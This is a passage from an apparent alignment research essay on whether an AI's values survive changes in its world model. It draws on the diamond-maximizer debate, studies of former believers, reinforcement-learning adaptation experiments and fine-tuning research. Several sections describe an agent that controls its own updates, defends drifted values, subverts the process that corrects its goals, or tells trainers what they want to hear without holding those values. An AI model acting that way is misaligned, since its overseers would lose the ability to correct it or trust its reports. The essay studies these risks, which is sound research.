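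Reflection of this kind itself changes the agent's ontology, because it adds the agent to its own picture of the world. One of Turner's open questions was whether the agent's values about being near diamonds would still activate properly if it had thought it was a robot and then learned that it was a program running across a server farm. He expected more thought to resolve this, but he did not propose an answer.

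This discovery can leave the agent's concept of a diamond unchanged but make it unclear what being "near" one means. One critic pointed out that the trainers reward approaching a diamond, which requires a concept of oneself, or at least of the body one controls, as well as a concept of a diamond. Turner replied that a representation of the space nearby would be enough. If he is right, a shard that responds to diamonds in the space around the robot's cameras will go on working as before. But an agent that plans ahead uses its world model to predict where it will be, and the new model may place it at the servers. It might then bring diamonds to the computers, keep its robots next to diamonds, or find that being near something no longer makes sense for it. As with de Blanc's corridor, the agent's past experience fits several of these readings, because during training it never had to distinguish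 its own location from the robot's.

Other parts of the diamond shard are less affected by this problem. Turner's agent also values producing diamonds, and the producer's location doesn't matter for that. Seeing diamonds falls in between, because an agent with thousands of cameras has to decide which views count as its own.

Ordinary training could correct a mistaken reading of "near", as long as reward still depended on where the robots were. In Turner's story, however, the agent starts to control its own updates at about this stage. If it adopts the new reading first, it will have the same reason to defend it as it would have had to defend the old one. Going back to an earlier version helps only if something detects that the meaning has changed, and the earlier version can't judge that because it has no concept of a server farm.

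### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the plan in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued first that it would not produce general intelligence, because training only on diamonds yields a simple robot that steers towards them. If the trainers add tasks that require thought, he said, reward will also promote goals related to understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his curriculum already included demanding tasks such as chess. He also suggested that reward could recombine skills the agent had learned by imitation, so that it surpassed the people it had copied. He didn't mind if the agent came to value understanding as well as diamonds. Soares's objection doesn't depend on ontology change and would be just as strong if the agent's concepts stayed fixed.

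His second objection was that the agent would learn to value proxies, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds rather than diamonds existing. Turner counted this among his main worries but asked why the proxies should replace the diamond value and not merely accompany it. He thought fairly simple measures might be enough to form a diamond shard. He also expected shards that compete for resources to find ways to trade. For example, the agent might use one kind of comet to make staples and another to make diamonds. Soares thought the agent was more likely to fill the universe with something that isn't diamond at all.

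A shard for glittering stones is wrong from the start, whatever happens to the agent's ontology, though later changes can make the error more harmful. A comment on Soares's post draws a comparison with falling birth rates. Motives that once reliably led people to have children now often don't, partly because contraception has separated sex from reproduction. New options were enough to cause this without a new concept of a child, and a more capable AI would also have new options.

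In his third objection, Soares said he saw no argument that an agent with many shards would settle on diamonds in particular once it reflected on its values. He suggested that most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about people out of sight, or less about those in front of them. The stronger feeling does not always win, either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but side with the unease on reflection.

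Turner answered that an agent whose decisions depend mainly on diamonds would reject any settlement that led to fewer of them. He found this argument quite strong but agreed that it needed much more work, including a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. The argument assumes that the diamond shard is already dominant and takes part in the reflection. Another commenter doubted the second assumption, arguing that shards for doing science or gaining power are more closely tied to planning and would have the most influence, while the agent would plan around weaker values as a person plans around a craving for ice cream. A third suggested rewarding the agent for reaching pro-diamond conclusions when it reflects. But by then the agent may understand its training, so it could give the desired answer without having the desired values.

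This objection, too, can hold even if the meaning of "diamond" never changes, because the agent may know exactly what a diamond is and still bargain most of its diamonds away. Turner's defence also depends on a stable concept, since the agent has to use its concept of a diamond to predict which settlement leads to fewer. But even a dominant diamond shard would not determine what "near" means for a program on a server farm. Of the problems raised in the exchange, Turner's own open question is therefore the one most directly about ontology change.

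Soares added that the original diamond problem asked for an AI that would definitely maximize diamond, because solving it would show researchers how to aim an AI at targets in general. Turner had not claimed to solve that problem, and he thought a pure maximizer was a poor first goal.

A later commenter was more optimistic about translating between ontologies. A language model knows so much about diamonds, from their crystal structure to their price, that only one mapping into another ontology would fit all of it well. This is de Blanc's method with far more evidence to constrain the mapping, and it may well work for diamonds. The commenter accepted that finding the concept would not make an agent value it. The mapping would also help little with "near", since facts about diamonds do not determine where an AI is.

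## People who learn quantum mechanics or leave a religion

Turner's agent is imaginary, so nobody can check what happens to its values. But people have been through real changes of ontology, and gradualists often point out that these cause little trouble. Their usual example is learning quantum mechanics. One LessWrong commenter remarked that physics undergraduates don't usually change their tastes in art or stop having sex after an introductory course.

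Moving from classical physics to quantum mechanics is a large change of theory. Classical physics describes a single history, in which each event either happens or doesn't. In the interpretation of quantum mechanics raised in the same discussion, many histories happen, each with its own weight. The weights come from complex numbers that can cancel out, so adding another way for something to happen can make it less likely. An agent whose goal referred to particles with definite positions would need a new goal or a translation of the old one. But students who learn quantum mechanics still care about things they cared about before, such as seeing their friends.

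### Adding an ontology and keeping the old one

According to the 2022 comment on shard theory, this happens because a person holds many ontologies at once. A student who has learned about wave functions still treats a table as solid when putting down a cup. The commenter concluded that evolution did not have to give people special machinery for ontological crises, and could hardly have done so for quantum mechanics, which none of our ancestors had to deal with.

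This is plausible, but quantum mechanics itself makes the students' task easier. It predicts that everyday objects behave almost exactly as people already thought, so "friend" and "painting" still refer to the same things. It conflicts with common sense mostly on matters about which students had no values to begin with. There are exceptions. For example, someone who believes that every possible accident happens in some history may wonder why they should buy insurance, but they can treat the histories' weights as probabilities and buy the same policy as before.

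If the explanation is right, the students keep their values because they keep the ontology those values belong to. Their example is therefore not evidence about agents that discard their old model, as de Blanc's robot did when it replaced its model of a four-place corridor.

Someone who uses several ontologies also needs a way to choose between them. Choosing is easy when one is for physics homework and another for making dinner, but harder when both apply to the same decision and conflict. A person deciding whether to pray can't easily use both a picture in which God listens and one in which nobody does.

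### Ontology or intelligence

The remark about undergraduates was a reply to an essay that disputed the claim that any level of intelligence can be paired with any goal. The essay's author reasoned that an agent expresses its goals in an ontology and that greater intelligence changes the ontology, so intelligence and goals can't be independent. The commenter offered physics students as a counterexample, because their ontology changes but their goals don't. The author asked whether a college course makes anyone orders of magnitude smarter. The commenter answered that if that matters, greater intelligence may change goals and ontology separately, and the change in ontology need not cause the change in goals.

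Another participant thought the effect on a person's goals depends on the ontology change. Ceasing to believe in an all-powerful and good God can transform them, while learning that solid objects consist of interacting forces may leave them unchanged. This participant expected that changing what "I" refers to would be especially disruptive, which fits the trouble Turner's robot has with "near" when it learns it runs on a server farm.

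This seems the better account. The students' goals survived one large change in their picture of the world, but other changes could still alter people's goals. To separate the effect of such changes from that of intelligence, we would want to study people whose picture of the world changes greatly while their intelligence stays the same, and people who lose their religious faith come fairly close.

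### What former believers value

Psychologists often measure values with a model by Shalom Schwartz, which has ten of them. They include tradition (accepting the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion), conformity, benevolence (concern for people close to one), universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and power. Saroglou, Karim and Day (2020), in *Personality and values of deconverts*, compared three groups of adults in Belgium: 126 believers with a religious upbringing, 123 people with such an upbringing who no longer believed in God, and 123 who had neither the upbringing nor the belief. Each filled in a 21-item questionnaire with a six-point scale. These are some of the average scores:

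| Value | Believers | Former believers | Never religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 |
| Conformity | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 |
| Benevolence | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 |
| Universalism | 5.11 | 5.11 | 5.16 |
| Power | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.61 |

Based on the averages and spreads that Saroglou and colleagues report, former believers score about 1.4 standard deviations below believers on tradition, a very large difference, and only 0.1 above people who were never religious. On conformity, the gaps with those two groups are 0.4 and 0.1, and on benevolence both are under 0.2.

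The values tied to the lost belief appeared to change while the rest stayed, but the way they were measured may partly explain this. The definition of tradition mentions religious customs, so a low score partly restates that the person is no longer religious. Benevolence had little room to change, because even people who were never religious scored above 5 out of 6. Upbringing may have a lasting effect. After adjusting for age and gender, a religious education predicted slightly higher benevolence (a standardized coefficient of 0.12), while current belief did not clearly predict it. For tradition, the coefficient was 0.53 for current belief and zero for religious education.

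American researchers have found that more of the old values survive. Daryl Van Tongeren of Hope College and his colleagues introduced the term "religious residue" for what remains after people stop identifying as religious. In the first study of *Religious residue* (2021), with 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, current believers rated themselves most helpful to others, followed by the formerly religious and then the never religious. In the second study, 1,626 people could give part of their payment to charity, and donations followed the same order. Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, objected that both studies first asked people about their religion, which may have prompted some of them to act generously. The third study in *Religious residue* used annual surveys of registered voters in New Zealand. People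 who left religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop, although many non-religious people volunteered too.

Van Tongeren also co-wrote *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (2021) with Philip Schwadel and others, a study that followed American adolescents into their twenties. On security, conformity and tradition, those who had left religion scored between those who stayed and those who never belonged. This residue of religion was strongest in former evangelicals. But Gayman (2021) reports in *‘Residue effect’* that people who had left also cared more about self-direction, hedonism and achievement than people who had never been religious. A residue can't explain that, since religious people tend to rate self-direction and hedonism lower. The researchers speculated that those who had left were enjoying new freedoms.

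The Belgian and American results may differ because the studies define leaving differently. Saroglou and colleagues asked about belief in God, whereas the American work asked about religious identity, and people can stop calling themselves Catholic without changing their minds about God. Some of the residue may therefore come from people whose picture of the world hardly changed. Others may never have believed firmly. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a conference poster on 1,304 American adults, found that only 20 percent of the formerly religious said they had once been deeply committed. It also found no difference in how current, former and never-religious people valued cooperation, which counts against the residue hypothesis.

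### Which changed first

A survey at one point in time can't show that losing faith changed anyone's values, because people with certain values may be more likely to leave their religion. The Belgian groups also differed in age. Believers were 40 years old on average, former believers 32 and the never religious 25. Once the researchers adjusted for age and gender, the differences in how much the groups valued power and hedonism were no longer statistically significant.

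Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, surveyed 632 Chinese Protestants repeatedly over three years, during which 188 gave up their faith. The leavers' values changed much like those of the people who stayed, except that their interest in stimulation rose more. But the leavers had different values from the start. According to *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* (Jarrett, 2018), they already placed less value on conformity, tradition and benevolence, and more on self-direction, hedonism and power.

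Hui and colleagues suggest that values and private beliefs had been changing together for years before anyone stopped calling themselves a Christian, as a gradualist would expect. Alternatively, these people may always have had such values, which eventually led them to choose a worldview to match. Three years of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. In *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, Chan, Lau and colleagues found that religion and values influenced each other in a related Chinese sample. Among the 695 people they followed for about three years, Christian affiliation predicted that people would later value tradition more and self-direction and hedonism less. Among the Christians, valuing benevolence predicted a later deepening of faith.

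All these questionnaires also measure only how important a value is to someone, not what the value applies to. This limitation matters more for AI than for the sociology of religion. A person who once kept promises because God commanded it, and now keeps them out of concern for others, may give the same answer before and after but behave differently when the two reasons conflict. Stable scores are therefore weak evidence that a value has kept its meaning.

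### Rewards that do not depend on beliefs

Physics students have another source of stability besides their many ontologies. A student who has just learned about wave functions still enjoys dinner as much as before, because the reward from food doesn't depend on a theory of matter. Someone replying to the 2022 comment made a related argument that animals sought to reproduce long before any of them had complex brains, so evolution only had to connect newer parts of the brain to older control circuits, not locate the concept of sex inside a sophisticated world model. Those older circuits often work through states of the body and chemicals in the blood.

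Another LessWrong commenter argued that people's core values are feelings, such as feeling loved, safe or competent. In this account, the brain computes these feelings from patterns in experience, starting with simple ones such as a caregiver's smile, and people develop concepts of the world to predict how to get more of these feelings. The commenter guessed that the brain keeps these computations fairly separate from the rest of what a person knows, because someone who could reason themselves into feeling loved might fail to notice that others were planning to kill them. If so, most changes of worldview would not change a person's core values.

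In a separate discussion, two researchers disagreed about how the brain does this. One held that human value estimates are not part of the world model, because the model is in the cortex and the estimates are in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. The other thought the estimates are part of the world model but suspected that they have a lot of built-in structure and are less flexible than the rest of it. If either is right, people are a poor example of the premise that values and the world model share the same learned representations.

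None of these informal arguments came with an experiment, but they weaken the inference that people must be robust because of how they learn. The shard-theory comment was probably right that evolution gave nobody an adaptation for handling quantum mechanics, but nobody needed one if the rewards that shape ordinary wants continue as before. In the small conservation network, this would mean that $k$, the strength of correction, never falls to zero for these values.

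Religion is a harder case because a former believer gets no bodily signal about whether to keep a fast or respect a custom. Most of the feedback on these choices comes from other people, and someone who leaves a congregation gradually loses its approval. The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, written by some of the residue researchers, reports that the residue seems to fade with time since leaving, as we would expect if the old feedback had been sustaining the values. Leaving can also affect feelings. A believer who felt loved by God may have to find that feeling elsewhere, and in the study by Hui and colleagues, about half of the leavers initially had fewer psychological symptoms while the other half had more.

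Even lifelong reward doesn't guarantee that a value keeps its original purpose, as the contraception example showed. A trained network usually lacks even that, because it has no counterpart to hunger or pain once training ends. If its weights are frozen, no reward can correct its values. If developers keep training it to predict new text after its reward has stopped, its concepts can change while $k$ is zero. A closer human comparison would be a student who lost all capacity for pleasure and pain at eighteen and then went to university. We can infer little from ordinary physics students about what that person would want at the end of the course.

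Gradualists have a better argument for language models. Physicists write about wave functions at work and about their children at home, and a model that learns from both kinds of text learns many ontologies along with the ways people combine them. It may inherit adjustments people have already made. This could work well for any theory people have lived with for a while, but a more capable system may arrive at theories nobody has held, and it would have no text to learn from about how to fit its values to them.

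Engineers could instead imitate a body's rewards by giving an AI a fixed reward signal for as long as it operates. De Blanc's objection that an agent may manipulate its reward channel would then apply. The signal would also stay the same if the AI, as its picture of the world improved, discovered that its designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

The two explanations of human stability lead to different predictions about an agent that keeps learning after its reward stops. If having many ontologies is enough to keep values stable, the agent's values should last as long as it still uses the old concepts. If people depend on lifelong reward for that stability, the agent's values should start to drift once the features they are based on change.

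## Reinforcement-learning agents whose environment changes

Researchers can change a trained reinforcement-learning agent's environment and then continue or withhold its reward, an experiment they can't run on a physics student. Model-based agents matter most for the gradualist reply. They learn to predict the situation and reward that will follow each action, and use these predictions to choose. A model-free agent learns directly from experience which actions lead to reward, and has to relearn what to do when the environment's dynamics change, as *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* notes. If a road closes, a model-based agent should be able to work out how this affects every route that used the road, including routes it has not tried since, but whether it does depends largely on what it has stored.

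### When a value function is correct

If one situation leads to another, the value of the first should equal the reward on the way plus the discounted value of the second. The Bellman equation states this for every situation $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$, and the maximum is over the possible actions. With finitely many situations and $\gamma$ below 1, exactly one value function satisfies the equation for a given reward function and world model. A value function that satisfies it is therefore correct only relative to that reward function and model.

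Suppose a delivery robot knows three places: a depot, a bridge and a village. At the depot it can sell its parcel for a reward of 5, which ends the trip, or drive to the bridge. From the bridge it drives on to the village, where delivery earns 10 and ends the trip. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the bridge has a value of 10. Driving there from the depot is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, which is more than the 5 for selling, so the depot has a value of 9 and the robot chooses to drive.

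Then it learns that the bridge has closed and the road now leads back to the depot. It corrects this one transition in its world model, while the rewards stay the same. The correct values are now 5 for the depot and 4.5 for the bridge, so the robot should sell. But it still has 9 and 10 in memory. If it recomputes only the depot, it gets 9 again, because that number agrees with the outdated value of the bridge. Recomputing both places in turn, starting with the bridge, gives these values:

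| Round | Bridge | Depot | Choice at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 9 | Drive |
| 1 | 8.10 | 7.29 | Drive |
| 2 | 6.56 | 5.90 | Drive |
| 3 | 5.31 | 5 | Sell |
| 4 | 4.50 | 5 | Sell |

The robot keeps choosing the closed bridge for two rounds because each wrong value supports the other. This is a simple form of value lag. The robot can correct it through computation alone, without further experience, and a robot that finished all four rounds before moving would never show it.

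### How MuZero and DreamerV3 share features

The robot's table has a separate entry for each place. Deep reinforcement-learning agents instead compute values from learned features, so the gradualist's premise about shared representations applies to them. MuZero and DreamerV3, both developed by DeepMind researchers, share features in different ways.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described MuZero as a model with three parts. One part turns observations, such as an Atari screen, into a hidden state. Another predicts the next hidden state and the reward that would follow a candidate action. The last part reads a value and a policy, a set of action probabilities, from the hidden state. To choose a move, MuZero searches through imagined sequences of actions. During training it compares its predictions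 with a recorded stretch of play and adds up the errors over $K$ steps:

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left( \ell^{\text{reward}}_k + \ell^{\text{value}}_k + \ell^{\text{policy}}_k \right) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The last term is weight decay. The three errors train all three parts together, including the one that produces the hidden state. Nothing requires that state to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen, or to match the true state of the game.

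MuZero therefore strongly satisfies the premise, because both evaluation and prediction shape its shared features. But its world model only has to cover what helps predict rewards, values and choices. If the conservation system worked this way and its ratings never distinguished live birds from recordings, training would not push it to represent the difference. If later ratings did distinguish them, the system would first have to learn that difference.

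*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, whose world model has a broader task. The model compresses observations into an internal state, predicts later states and rewards, and reconstructs the original observations. A separate network, the critic, estimates values from the internal state, and another, the actor, chooses actions. Both learn mainly from imagined sequences that the world model generates.

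In this design, the critic mostly uses the world model's representation without training it. However, the critic also learns from recorded experience, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined experience. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues stopped the reward and value errors from shaping the representation, which implies that they normally do. They also tried stopping the reconstruction errors instead, and found that DreamerV3's performance depends mainly on reconstruction.

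Both designs satisfy the shared-representation premise, but DreamerV3 is closer to what gradualists have in mind. It can learn to represent a loudspeaker before anyone has rated one, so its critic may need only a few ratings to treat it differently from a bird. But prediction can also change the features with little influence from the critic, as in the small conservation network. MuZero's value errors affect its features more strongly, so its values should lag less, but it is more vulnerable to a biased reward.

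### A reward that changes in one corner

In 2020 a group of researchers tested whether such agents can work out the wider consequences of a local change. Their test, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, called Local Change Adaptation or LoCA, uses an environment with two goals at opposite ends. It has three phases:

1. The agent trains everywhere. The first goal pays 4 and the second pays 2, so from most places it learns to go to the first.
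2. The first goal now pays only 1. The agent starts near it, inside a zone that it cannot leave, so it experiences the lower reward but sees nothing else.
3. The agent again starts all over the environment, and the researchers measure how much more training it needs before it heads for the second goal.

An agent that updated its model and worked out the consequences during the second phase would need no further training. The researchers measure any shortfall as regret, roughly the number of training steps lost. In a grid of 100 squares, an agent that fully recomputed its values at every step had zero regret, even when they made it learn its model more slowly. An agent with the same kind of model that made only one value update per step, for the square it was on, had a regret of about 1,700. A model-free agent had a regret of about 14,900.

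Agents adapted worse when their models predicted further ahead. Among agents that updated only the current square, regret was about 1,700 when the model predicted one step, about 24,900 when it predicted two and about 34,800 when it predicted five. A model that predicts several steps ahead has the agent's old policy built into it, because it predicts what will happen if the agent keeps acting as it did when it learned the model. Planning with the model therefore tends to reproduce that policy.

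The researchers then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. MuZero's regret was about 2,200 at its best setting, much lower than a model-free agent's 7,300. It was still far from zero, even though the task is much simpler than the Atari games at which MuZero excelled. Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that MuZero's model depended too much on its old policy, but said they needed more experiments to be sure.

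A follow-up paper, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022), simplified the test by checking whether an agent ever came close to the best possible return during the second phase. Three simple model-based agents learned about equally well at first, but only one adapted, by recomputing the values of randomly chosen places. The other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A model-free agent did better than those two because it kept going to the first goal and collecting its reward of 1. An agent can therefore do worse with partly updated values than with completely outdated ones.

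Wan and colleagues attributed part of MuZero's failure to updating values only for situations it visits. The delivery robot similarly recomputes the value of the depot but not of the bridge. Having shared features, changing in small steps and receiving the new reward were not enough to make MuZero's values keep up. The simple agent had zero regret, so the experience available in the second phase was sufficient in principle.

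### Stale experience in the world model

Wan and colleagues also tested DreamerV2 (DreamerV3's predecessor) and an older agent called PlaNet. Each controlled a two-part arm from camera images, and neither adapted. PlaNet plans by searching with its world model and has no value function, so an outdated value function can't explain its failure. Its reward predictions went wrong in much the same way as DreamerV2's.

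Both agents train their world models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. In a large buffer, old records in which the first goal gives a reward of 4 outnumber the new ones for a long time. When the researchers cleared the buffer at each change and refilled it with new episodes, the model learned the new reward but lost its predictions for the rest of the environment. Training on one corner of the environment had overwritten what the network had learned about other places, a failure called catastrophic forgetting.

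*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) fixed this problem by changing which records the buffer deletes. Its buffer deletes the oldest record from the neighbourhood of the new one, whereas an ordinary full buffer deletes the oldest record overall. A separate network, trained at the start and then left unchanged, defines the neighbourhood by placing situations close together if the agent can get from one to the other in few actions. The buffer therefore removes old records about the changed goal while keeping those from places the agent no longer visits.

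With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best possible return. DreamerV2 correctly predicted about 1 for the first goal. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted about 2.5 for that goal, more than the second goal's 2, so even perfect planning would have favoured the wrong goal. With a small buffer, it predicted the first goal correctly but forgot the second. In a version of Mountain Car, the new buffer needed about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary one.

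These past failures therefore don't prove that deep networks can't adapt. They also had different causes. MuZero's outdated values count as value lag because they may not match even its current model. An agent that predicts a reward of 2.5 for a goal that gives 1 has a wrong world model, but its values may match that model perfectly.

The repair has limits that matter when an agent's ontology changes. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only the rewards, and they used tasks where exploration was easy. Reaching a goal with the arm took about 25 actions. They note that the map of neighbourhoods would need updating if the transitions changed. Their buffer works because this map already identifies which old experiences concern the same place as the new one. An agent whose concepts are changing may have to work that out again.

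### World-model agents in 2025 and 2026

More recent research often concerns continual reinforcement learning, in which tasks or conditions keep changing. *Before We Adapt* (2026) notes that model-based agents are still studied less in this setting than model-free ones. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from LoCA that learning a model and planning with it do not ensure that an agent revises outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. It adds that a local change of reward is too narrow a test to show that an agent can do this in general.

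Changes in transitions are closer to learning that the bridge has closed. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes an agent built on DreamerV3 that detects such changes, discards old experience and retrains its world model on the new dynamics. It keeps its encoder, the part that turns observations into features, and recovers. This is encouraging for gradualists because one agent's behavior caught up after its model of the environment changed. But because the agent kept its encoder, it learned the new facts largely in its old concepts, which is a milder change than an ontological crisis.

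*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) also starts from DreamerV3 and combines detection of unfamiliar conditions with automatic fine-tuning. Both methods must first detect a change. A closed road soon causes bad predictions, but if a feature the system values comes to include recorded birdsong as well as live birds, there may be no bad predictions, because the system can predict the recordings just as accurately.

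Another approach is to store no values, so that none can become outdated when the model changes. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, built an agent that updates a shallow world model as it goes and plans only from the latest version. In their tests it learned new tasks without forgetting old ones, and outperformed agents that combined deep world models with various techniques to prevent forgetting. However, the agent takes its reward function from outside, so somebody has to specify the goal in terms that still apply when the model changes, which is de Blanc's problem again.

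The actor, the part of an agent that chooses actions, can also forget what the world model retains. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) makes this contrast in its title and proposes "dream rehearsal" as the remedy. Such forgetting is a problem for co-adaptation even when the world model is sound, because the actor no longer uses the knowledge that the model retains.

### People after a change of route

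Psychologists have compared how people respond to changes in reward and to changes in transitions. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences. In one condition, the two rewards have been swapped. In the other, the third pictures have been swapped, but each still leads to its original reward. Participants then choose between the two starting pictures, which they haven't seen since the first stage. Either change makes the starting picture that was originally worse the better choice.

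Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people revised their choices less well after the transitions changed than after the rewards changed. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites their result as evidence that people may store something between a full world model and a list of values. This is the successor representation, which records how often, with a discount for delay, each situation leads to every other one. The value of a situation is then

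$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\, R(s'),$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward for arriving at $s'$ and $M(s,s')$ is the stored discounted number of arrivals. For the delivery robot, a drive from the depot reaches the village after two steps, which counts as 0.9 arrivals. If the reward for delivery fell from 10 to 4, the robot would multiply 0.9 by 4, get 3.6 and sell the parcel for 5 instead. If the bridge closed, the stored 0.9 would be wrong, and the robot would keep driving until it had relearned that number.

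This explains why an agent can use one kind of news more easily than another. *Reward Bases* likewise notes that an agent with a stored successor matrix can recompute its values immediately when rewards change. Researchers do not yet know how people learn such a representation. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) used reaction times to compare possible learning rules.

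The result also limits how far the gradualist can appeal to human robustness. People's preferences may lag when they learn that familiar actions lead somewhere new, even in a task with only a few pictures. But these participants presumably wanted the larger reward throughout, and being slower to work out how to get it is not evidence that they had come to want something else.

### Byrnes's agent and Demski's correction

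Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has described a possible advanced AI with a world model, a value function and a planner that all keep learning after deployment. The value function assigns values to concepts in the world model, including abstract ones, so the same camera image can have different values depending on whether the agent interprets it as someone writing odd symbols or as someone differentiating both sides of an equation. Reward updates the value function as the agent operates. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubted that deployed systems must learn this way.

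According to Byrnes, the agent needs to update its values because new ideas don't come with values attached. If someone tells it to try differentiating both sides of an equation, it has to learn when that idea is useful. If it wants to invent a better microscope and realizes that a smaller laser would help, it should come to value the smaller laser too. The world model can gain new concepts faster than the value function learns how valuable they are, and until the value function catches up, the agent plans with the values it has.

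Byrnes first described the danger as a value function that might differ from the reward function. Demski replied that the two are supposed to differ. If an agent receives reward for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value, because the agent will soon be at the bottom. Demski said a value function is aligned with a reward function when it solves the Bellman equation for that reward and a given world model, and Byrnes accepted the correction.

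Under Demski's definition, an agent can become misaligned without any change to its value function. The delivery robot's values of 9 and 10 were aligned until it corrected its model of the bridge. The definition doesn't cover whether the reward is a good one. Demski later suggested a broader standard, under which the values should be reliably good predictions and almost never catastrophically wrong.

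In another discussion, a commenter agreed that updates to a world model start to invalidate an agent's cached habits, but pointed out that human brains cope with the same problem. The commenter also thought that a better world model could help improve the agent's utility function, and that the agent has to make such updates to avoid an ontological crisis. But an agent won't make them automatically unless it has already learned a procedure for finding the concepts its utility function needs. The LoCA experiments support the point about cached habits, but they don't test such a procedure, because the places and goals remained the same places and goals throughout.

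### Lag and a lasting change of goal

Researchers could tell a lag from a lasting change in what an agent pursues by keeping the environment fixed, continuing to give the intended reward, and allowing the agent enough varied experience and computation. If the agent goes back to pursuing what earns that reward, the change was a lag. A lag may still do serious harm, since a robot can destroy something before its learning process corrects the error.

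How long the problem lasts does not reliably indicate how hard it is to correct. Suppose the bridge reopens after the robot has learned to sell at the depot. The robot never goes back to the bridge, so it doesn't find out and keeps taking 5 when a drive is worth 9. It could do this for years, but a few forced visits to the bridge would be enough to correct it.

If reward and value updates instead stop while the bridge still has its old value of 10, the robot keeps heading for the bridge after it closes. Its world model keeps learning and finds quicker routes there, so the robot gets better at reaching a place that no longer leads to a delivery. Its designers valued the bridge only as a way to the village, but in practice the robot now pursues it as an end in itself, and nothing in its learning process will correct this.

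The lag formula predicts drift once correction stops. Testing this would require continuing an agent's predictive training after its reward had ended. None of the LoCA experiments did so, because the agents kept receiving reward where the change had happened, so the experiments can't show whether many ontologies or lifelong reward explains human stability.

DreamerV3 would be an interesting agent for such a test because its world model predicts rewards. Its critic could keep learning from imagined trajectories after real reward had stopped, and might adjust correctly to a closed bridge. But its updates would depend on the reward predictor. If that predictor gave recorded birdsong the same score as live birds, the critic would overvalue every plan that led to a loudspeaker. The agent could then pursue recordings even though its values satisfied the Bellman equation for the predicted rewards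 and kept pace with the world model.

A temporary lag can also become permanent if the agent can interfere with its own updates, as Turner's diamond agent could. Byrnes compared reward to an outside process that edits the agent's utility function, and warned that the agent may have an incentive to subvert that process. A robot that still valued the bridge for its own sake might block the update that would stop it from going there.

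## Language models fine-tuned on new facts or narrow tasks

A language model's values show mainly in its answers: what it recommends, what it refuses and whom it says it would harm. These values are harder to measure than a robot's choice between two goals, so researchers who fine-tune a model on something narrow compare its answers on other subjects before and after the training.

Most such experiments use supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a request with an answer, and the gradient updates make that answer more probable. Many of the experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The loss depends only on the answers in the training data, so a model fine-tuned on Python code gets no signal about how to advise a lonely user. How it treats that user afterwards depends on which of the features used for both tasks the updates changed.

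### Traits as directions in a model's activations

The numbers that a layer produces while the model works are its activations. To find a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, or excessive flattery, researchers can prompt a model to show the trait, prompt it to suppress the trait, and subtract one set of average activations from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

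Researchers call the result a persona vector. It might reflect only something that accompanies the trait, such as longer answers, so they test it by steering. They add a multiple of the vector while the model writes, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. If a positive $\alpha$ makes the answers more sycophantic and a negative one makes them less so, the vector affects the behaviour.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector $b$ to a model's activations, whatever the input. If $b = \alpha v$, where $v$ is a steering vector, the fine-tuned model behaves as though it were being steered in every conversation, including those about subjects that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

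### Outdated bird names

In late 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 208 obsolete bird names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Each example asked for a species of bird and gave one of these names as the answer. The model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

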